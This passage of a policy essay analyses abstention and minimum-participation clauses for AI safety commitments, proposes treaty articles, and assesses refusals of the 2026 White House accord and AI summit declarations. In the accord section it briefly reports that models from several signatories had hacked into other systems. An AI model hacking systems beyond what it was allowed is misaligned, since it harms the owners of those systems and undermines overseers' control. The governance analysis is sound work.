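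These treaties often count both countries and weight. Kyoto needed 55 countries as well as 55% of the relevant emissions. According to McEvoy and colleagues, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1986. If an agreement needs both enough parties and two thirds of the weight to start, a developer with more than a third of the weight can block it alone by not joining. That developer couldn't do so under a rule like the EU's, where the agreement fails only if the abstainers have both enough members and enough weight.

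A country that hopes to free-ride may accept a minimum participation rule because it benefits from keeping the others in. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) modelled this choice in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, and McEvoy and colleagues summarize the result as an increase in participation. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015) found that requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power may secure a lower minimum that lets it stay out. F might likewise press for a threshold of two because it expects to be the one abstainer. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, describe the underlying problem, which is that parties are tempted to free-ride by not joining if an institution binds only its members.

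The threat to let the agreement fail must also be believable. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, argued in an assessment report that in most cases it is not, and that a minimum may work better as a way to coordinate. In the game, the threat works only because four compliers gain nothing by carrying on. If the benefit per complier were 1.1 instead of 1, they would get 4.4 − 4 = 0.4 each and would rather continue. E could foresee this and abstain, whatever Article 5 provides. The drafter should therefore set the threshold at the point where the remaining developers would stop.

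Assurance contracts apply the same idea to money. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, backers pay only if a project reaches its target. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that future AI agents able to develop AI or run AI companies could make similar commitments, such as not exceeding certain capabilities without sufficient safeguards as long as others do the same. An assurance contract removes the fear of being the only one to pay, but people may still be tempted to let others pay. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organizer pay signatories a bonus if the target is missed. In the six-developer game, even a small bonus would remove the outcome in which three or more abstain, because each of them would rather sign and collect the bonus. A foundation or government would have to fund it.

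*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that individual researchers pledge to stop work on advancing AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier developer sign. The organizers would verify signatories' employment but keep their names confidential until the pledge was triggered, and would publish a running count for each company without naming it. Signatories could withdraw, and would have to if they changed jobs. The secrecy protects people who could lose their jobs or visas. Developers making a shared commitment need less secrecy, and they need to know which developers are abstaining.

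The pledge combines the two kinds of condition. At least *N* people must sign within each company, and the pledge takes effect only if all seven companies listed in the proposal reach that number. If *N* is 100 and six companies have 300 signatories each but the seventh has 60, nobody stops work, so the staff of one company can block the rest. Requiring 100 signatories at any five of the seven would remove that veto, but it might make the pledge less attractive to researchers who fear that the remaining companies would pull ahead.

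*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes an agreement among American states that uses the weaker condition. Each state promises to give its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electoral votes, 270 of 538, have made the same promise. No particular state has to join for the agreement to take effect.

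The developers' commitment changes from "We will wait sixty days if all our rivals do" to "We will wait sixty days while at least five of the six parties do." F alone can then no longer release everyone, but once F has abstained, any of the other five can. The word "while" means that the condition must still hold after the start. Each developer also has to make the same change in its own safety framework, or F's refusal may release it from the commitment there. Articles 3 and 4 are still necessary because the minimum-participation rule places no obligations on those who stay out.

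### Duration, review and late entry

> Article 6. An abstention lasts twelve months, and the abstainer may renew it by updating its reasons. An abstainer from a limit on pace may not renew if the evaluators find that its models are the most advanced. An abstainer may join at any time on the same terms as the participants. A participant may become an abstainer after 90 days' notice. Article 3 binds every non-participating party for as long as the measure lasts.

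A yearly renewal makes F reconsider and gives it a chance to join without embarrassment if the tests have proved useful. The clause excepts the most advanced developer because abstaining from a pace limit does the most harm when the abstainer leads. If F took the lead, it would have to join the commitment or leave the framework, and it might well leave. The drafter has to decide whether that risk is worse than tolerating a leader that doesn't wait.

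Participants need the notice period so that nobody abandons a wait halfway through when a rival releases something impressive. A departing participant counts towards the threshold, so if F has already abstained, that participant's departure ends the measure for everybody.

Late joiners should pay their share from the day they join, without arrears, which would give them a reason to stay out. Waiving arrears rewards delay, so to limit this, F should still complete whatever it promised in its declaration for the time it was outside.

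### A clause for states

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that industry leaders' September proposals for a slowdown relied on cooperation between companies and, to an extent, on government regulation. Under a treaty instead, governments, not developers, would choose whether to abstain, and a developer may disagree with its government's choice.

> Article 7. If a state abstains, the measure does not apply to AI development on its territory. A developer there may still adopt the measure by agreement with the treaty's inspectors, and the state must not prevent or penalize this. If a state participates, the measure applies to all AI development on its territory, whoever owns the developer.

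A state abstains or participates on behalf of its territory. If it abstains because it distrusts the treaty, a developer there can still choose to follow the measure on its own behalf. If the state participates, developers there have no separate right to abstain, and an unwilling one has to take its objection to its own legislature or courts. Territory is a better test than nationality because large developers work across borders. Google DeepMind, for instance, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

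A developer in a participating state could evade the measure by moving its training to an abstaining one, much as banned imports can enter the EU through the ports of a state that does not apply the ban. The abstaining state's duty not to obstruct should therefore forbid it from accepting training runs that developers move there to avoid the measure, or from offering subsidies for such moves. Inspectors could look for new data centres whose customers come mainly from participating states.

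A threshold based on the number of states makes little sense, since most states have no frontier developer. But five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so a threshold weighted by ownership would give the United States a veto. That may be realistic for a limit on the pace of AI development, but it would be a mistake for sharing incident reports, because other countries can usefully share reports without the United States.

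Checking compliance is harder between states than between companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that no global authority can enforce an agreement, and that developers can copy and modify a model's weights and train models covertly. It may also be unclear what counts as a dangerous capability until someone has built it. The largest facilities are easier to find. OpenAI's data centres had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the power used by about 1.5 million American homes. A treaty could require states to declare every data centre above a certain electrical capacity and let inspectors check its chips and records. An abstaining state should also have to accept these inspections, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it was speeding up while the others waited.

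These inspections would miss a copied model running at a small site, and would reveal what a large site was training only if inspectors could examine its records and software. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. A treaty that limits the pace of development would need the inspections to be in place first. Until the tools exist, states could use the clause in commitments on audits or incident reports, where an undetected breach by one state does not undo the others' work.

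## Judging whether a refusal was constructive

Nobody has signed a clause like the one above, so a company or government that declines an AI commitment today does so without agreed terms. It promises nothing to the participants, and they have no rule for telling a tolerable refusal from a damaging one. Five questions, adapted from the European rule and the model clause, can serve as tests:

1. Did the refuser declare its refusal and give reasons?
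2. Did the commitment go ahead without it?
3. Did the refuser keep from obstructing the participants?
4. Did it take equivalent measures of its own?
5. Did others leave afterwards?

The refuser alone controls its declaration, its own safety measures and how it treats the participants. Everyone else also affects whether the commitment goes ahead and whether others leave, so the leading developer can do a lot of damage by refusing, even if it behaves well.

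Only the reasons a developer states for refusing should count, because outsiders who guess at a motive tend to pick one that suits their own argument. Obstruction is the hardest thing to check because most lobbying is private, and a lack of public reports doesn't show that none took place. If another company leaves the commitment, its exit counts against the refuser only if something links it to the refusal, for example if the departing company cites it. If drafters soften a text to win over a party that then refuses anyway, the commitment has survived only in part.

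Cyprus's 2008 abstention on the Kosovo mission does well on these tests. The mission went ahead, and Cyprus later let the Council extend it. The refusals of AI commitments are harder to judge, partly because those who refused have explained less.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took about a week to put together. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. He sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, according to Stan. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the executives Donald Trump had invited to lunch on 29 September 2026. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, according to Politico's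 sources.

Trump signed the accord that day with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Huang and Zuckerberg. As Mascellino sets out, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
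- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, which models from several of the signatories had recently done.

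The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties and at first had no timetable. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

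The accord requires little. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that the six companies already followed several of the practices, and Gan expects the accord to slow nobody down. Zuckerberg described it as something "that the whole industry could come to". A drafter who wants the whole industry to join will usually write an undemanding text, as Underdal's law predicts, but no stricter draft of this accord is known to have been weakened to win a signature.

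The timetable came later. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and agreed dates with the six companies on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all the December deadlines by forming a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan, before the auditor had examined any models.

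### Microsoft and Amazon

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Most of the 31 guests counted in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) did not sign either. Microsoft and Amazon stand out because they develop their own advanced models and had accepted earlier commitments, including the 2023 White House promises, the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice.

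Neither company is known to have given a reason. Both signed a Trump administration pledge in March 2026 to keep data centres from raising household electricity bills, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), so they don't refuse the administration's pledges as a rule. Without stated reasons, the six signatories cannot tell whether the two companies would sign a revised text, or which of the four layers they would accept as written.

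The accord went ahead anyway. If all eight companies had belonged to a framework with a European-style limit of one third, defeating the measure would have taken three abstentions.

Nobody has reported any obstruction by Microsoft or Amazon. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because each signatory is responsible for managing its own models under the accord, which leaves an outsider little to obstruct. A more demanding commitment would be a better test of their restraint. Each company could hinder a signatory if it wanted to, because Microsoft has long supplied computing power to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic.

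Microsoft has done more than Amazon, at least publicly, that might count as an equivalent measure. In the month of the accord, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October, Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

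The draft concerns how a model should behave, so it overlaps with the accord's internal controls but can't replace an outside auditor or a board committee. An agreement Microsoft made several months before the accord comes closer to the auditing layer. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions of their models before release. The accord's auditor would instead examine whether the company's controls work.

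Amazon is not known to have announced anything comparable since September. It still has obligations in Europe and the safety framework it published in 2025 to meet its Seoul promise.

Most of these measures predate the accord. They still count when judging how much risk a refusal adds, because an outside test finds the same faults no matter when the company agreed to it. They don't count as something offered in exchange for staying out, since the company would have taken them anyway. Microsoft therefore scores better on safety than on what it offered in return.

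No signatory is known to have left because of the two companies, and all six were still taking part in December. But two months is a short time, and nobody had yet had to meet a deadline.

### Governments at AI summits

Governments have usually been more willing than companies to explain their refusals. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

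A British government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement, but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Britain signed other agreements at the same summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, much as xAI later accepted one chapter of the EU code. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which continued to test advanced models. That work addresses the security risks Britain was concerned about, but not the statement's aims of widening access to AI and limiting its environmental impact.

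Britain objected partly because the text did too little. Reluctant parties usually want a statement softened, but drafters could have met this objection only by adding something on security, and other governments might then have refused.

The United States gave no comparable explanation for declining the text. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. This was the administration's general position on AI, and he did not present it as the reason for rejecting the statement, which imposed no regulations. It is not publicly known whether the drafters had already softened the text in the hope of an American signature.

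A year later the same two governments signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, along with more than 80 others. American policy had not moved far, since Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary, non-binding initiatives, so a government could hold Kratsios' view and still sign it. This doesn't show that anyone weakened the text for the United States, but it does make a refuser's later signature poor evidence that refusing was a mistake, unless the later text is as demanding as the earlier one.

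Refusals matter more in military AI, where the largest powers account for much of the danger. Earlier the same month, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI, but only 35 endorsed its declaration, according to Reuters. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. It also called for governments to share information about their national oversight, but only where consistent with national security. An exception like that makes a text easier to sign, though it isn't known to have been added for a particular government.

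The United States and China both stayed out, and neither is known to have given a formal reason. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries went ahead. This describes the free-riding problem well, but it is his view of governments in general, not an American or Chinese explanation.

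The United States had endorsed the documents from the previous two summits, in 2023 and 2024. It had also written its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 states joined. If the Pentagon still follows those principles, they are a substantial equivalent to the A Coruña text, but it is unclear from outside how far it does. China endorsed the 2023 summit document but not the 2024 one.

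About 60 countries supported the 2024 document, so the number fell by roughly 25 in a year and a half. China's refusal in 2024 preceded that fall, and the American refusal coincided with it. Either might have encouraged others to stay away. But governments had other reasons to hesitate in early 2026, including tension between the United States and its European allies, and the later declaration was a different text. We therefore can't tell from these figures who caused the fall.

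The tests hardly apply when only two governments are involved, because a joint commitment cannot go ahead if either refuses. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported one such refusal in October, which was a veto whatever Trump's reasons were. But after meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails.

### Whether signing changes anything

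The harm done by a refusal depends on what the developer would have done if it had signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the promises that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

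The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which the paper gives two different averages, 17% and 23%. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the detailed results show it with full marks, which adds 100 ÷ 16, or about 6 percentage points.

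These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some scores are also too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks.

The study cannot show what effect signing had, because it doesn't compare the signatories with companies that didn't sign or with their own earlier conduct. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, companies with good practices sign early, and signing changes those practices little.

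In a rough comparison, the companies that later signed Trump's accord and the two that declined scored about the same on past disclosure. Five of the six signatories were in the study (xAI was not), and they averaged 71%. Microsoft and Amazon, which declined, averaged 70%.

The signatories and the two companies that declined did differ on one indicator that resembles the accord's third layer. By the end of 2024, all five signatories had documented using outsiders to attack their models, while Microsoft and Amazon had not. Such testing is not an audit, a company that scored zero may only have published nothing, and the data are nearly two years old. The difference does not explain why the two companies declined. But an outside auditor might change more at Microsoft and Amazon than at Anthropic, which already hosts outside evaluators.

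Later assessments of other promises are no more encouraging. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by not publishing full details of its safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company replied that it was keeping its promises. Rost and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were also critical in 2026. None of these assessments compares signatories with similar companies that refused to sign.

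If signatories keep only part of a promise, a refuser gains less by staying out. Suppose that in the six-developer game without rivalry, every signatory carries out a share *c* of the measure, at the same share of the cost and with the same share of the benefit. F then compares:

payoff for joining = 6*c* − 4*c* = 2*c*

payoff for abstaining = 5*c*

F gains 3*c* by abstaining, where *c* is the level of compliance. That is 3 with full compliance, about 1.6 at the study's average score of 0.53, and about 0.4 at Apple's score of 0.13. Disclosure scores are a crude measure of effort, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. F also loses less by joining when compliance is low, so refusing a badly kept promise is weak evidence that the refuser wanted to free-ride.

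Poor compliance causes a different problem when abstaining has a price. If nobody checks whether signatories comply, F can sign, do nothing and still get what the other five produce. Its payoff is then 5*c*, whereas abstaining openly at a price of *t* gives it 5*c* − *t*. Any positive price therefore gives F a reason to sign without complying, which is worse than an honest refusal because the others believe that F is complying. The participants have to be able to detect and punish broken promises before they charge anyone for abstaining.

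The accord will soon offer a better comparison than any of these studies. Six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and two similar companies, Microsoft and Amazon, have not. If the six hire auditors and the other two do not, that will be some evidence that signing changed the six companies' behaviour. If all eight do, the accord may have made no difference, or Microsoft and Amazon may have followed their rivals. The result can only be suggestive with so few companies, and researchers would first need to record which of the eight already had an auditor when they were invited to sign. Because hiring an auditor is the easiest part of the promise to keep, researchers would also have to look at what the auditors did.

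### The cases compared

In the table, "none known" means no public report of the conduct exists, which is weaker than evidence that it did not happen. The table includes Meta's refusal of the EU code for comparison.

| Refuser and commitment | Declared with reasons? | Went ahead? | Obstruction | Equivalent measures | Others left afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, Kosovo mission, 2008 | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
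| United Kingdom, Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes, with about 60 countries | None known | Partly, through its AI Security Institute | None known |
| United States, Paris statement, 2025 | No formal reason known | Yes, with about 60 countries | None known | Unknown | None known |
| Meta, EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Required by law, but their quality is unknown | None known |
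| United States, A Coruña declaration, 2026 | No formal reason known | Yes, with 35 of 85 countries | None known | Its own 2023 declaration, if it still follows it | Fewer signed than in 2024, cause unknown |
| China, A Coruña declaration, 2026 | No formal reason known | Yes, with 35 of 85 countries | None known | Unknown | Fewer signed than in 2024, cause unknown |
| Microsoft, White House accord, 2026 | No | Yes, with six companies | None known | Partly, through government testing and a draft code | None known by early December |
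| Amazon, White House accord, 2026 | No | Yes, with six companies | None known | Earlier commitments only; anything newer is unknown | None known by early December |
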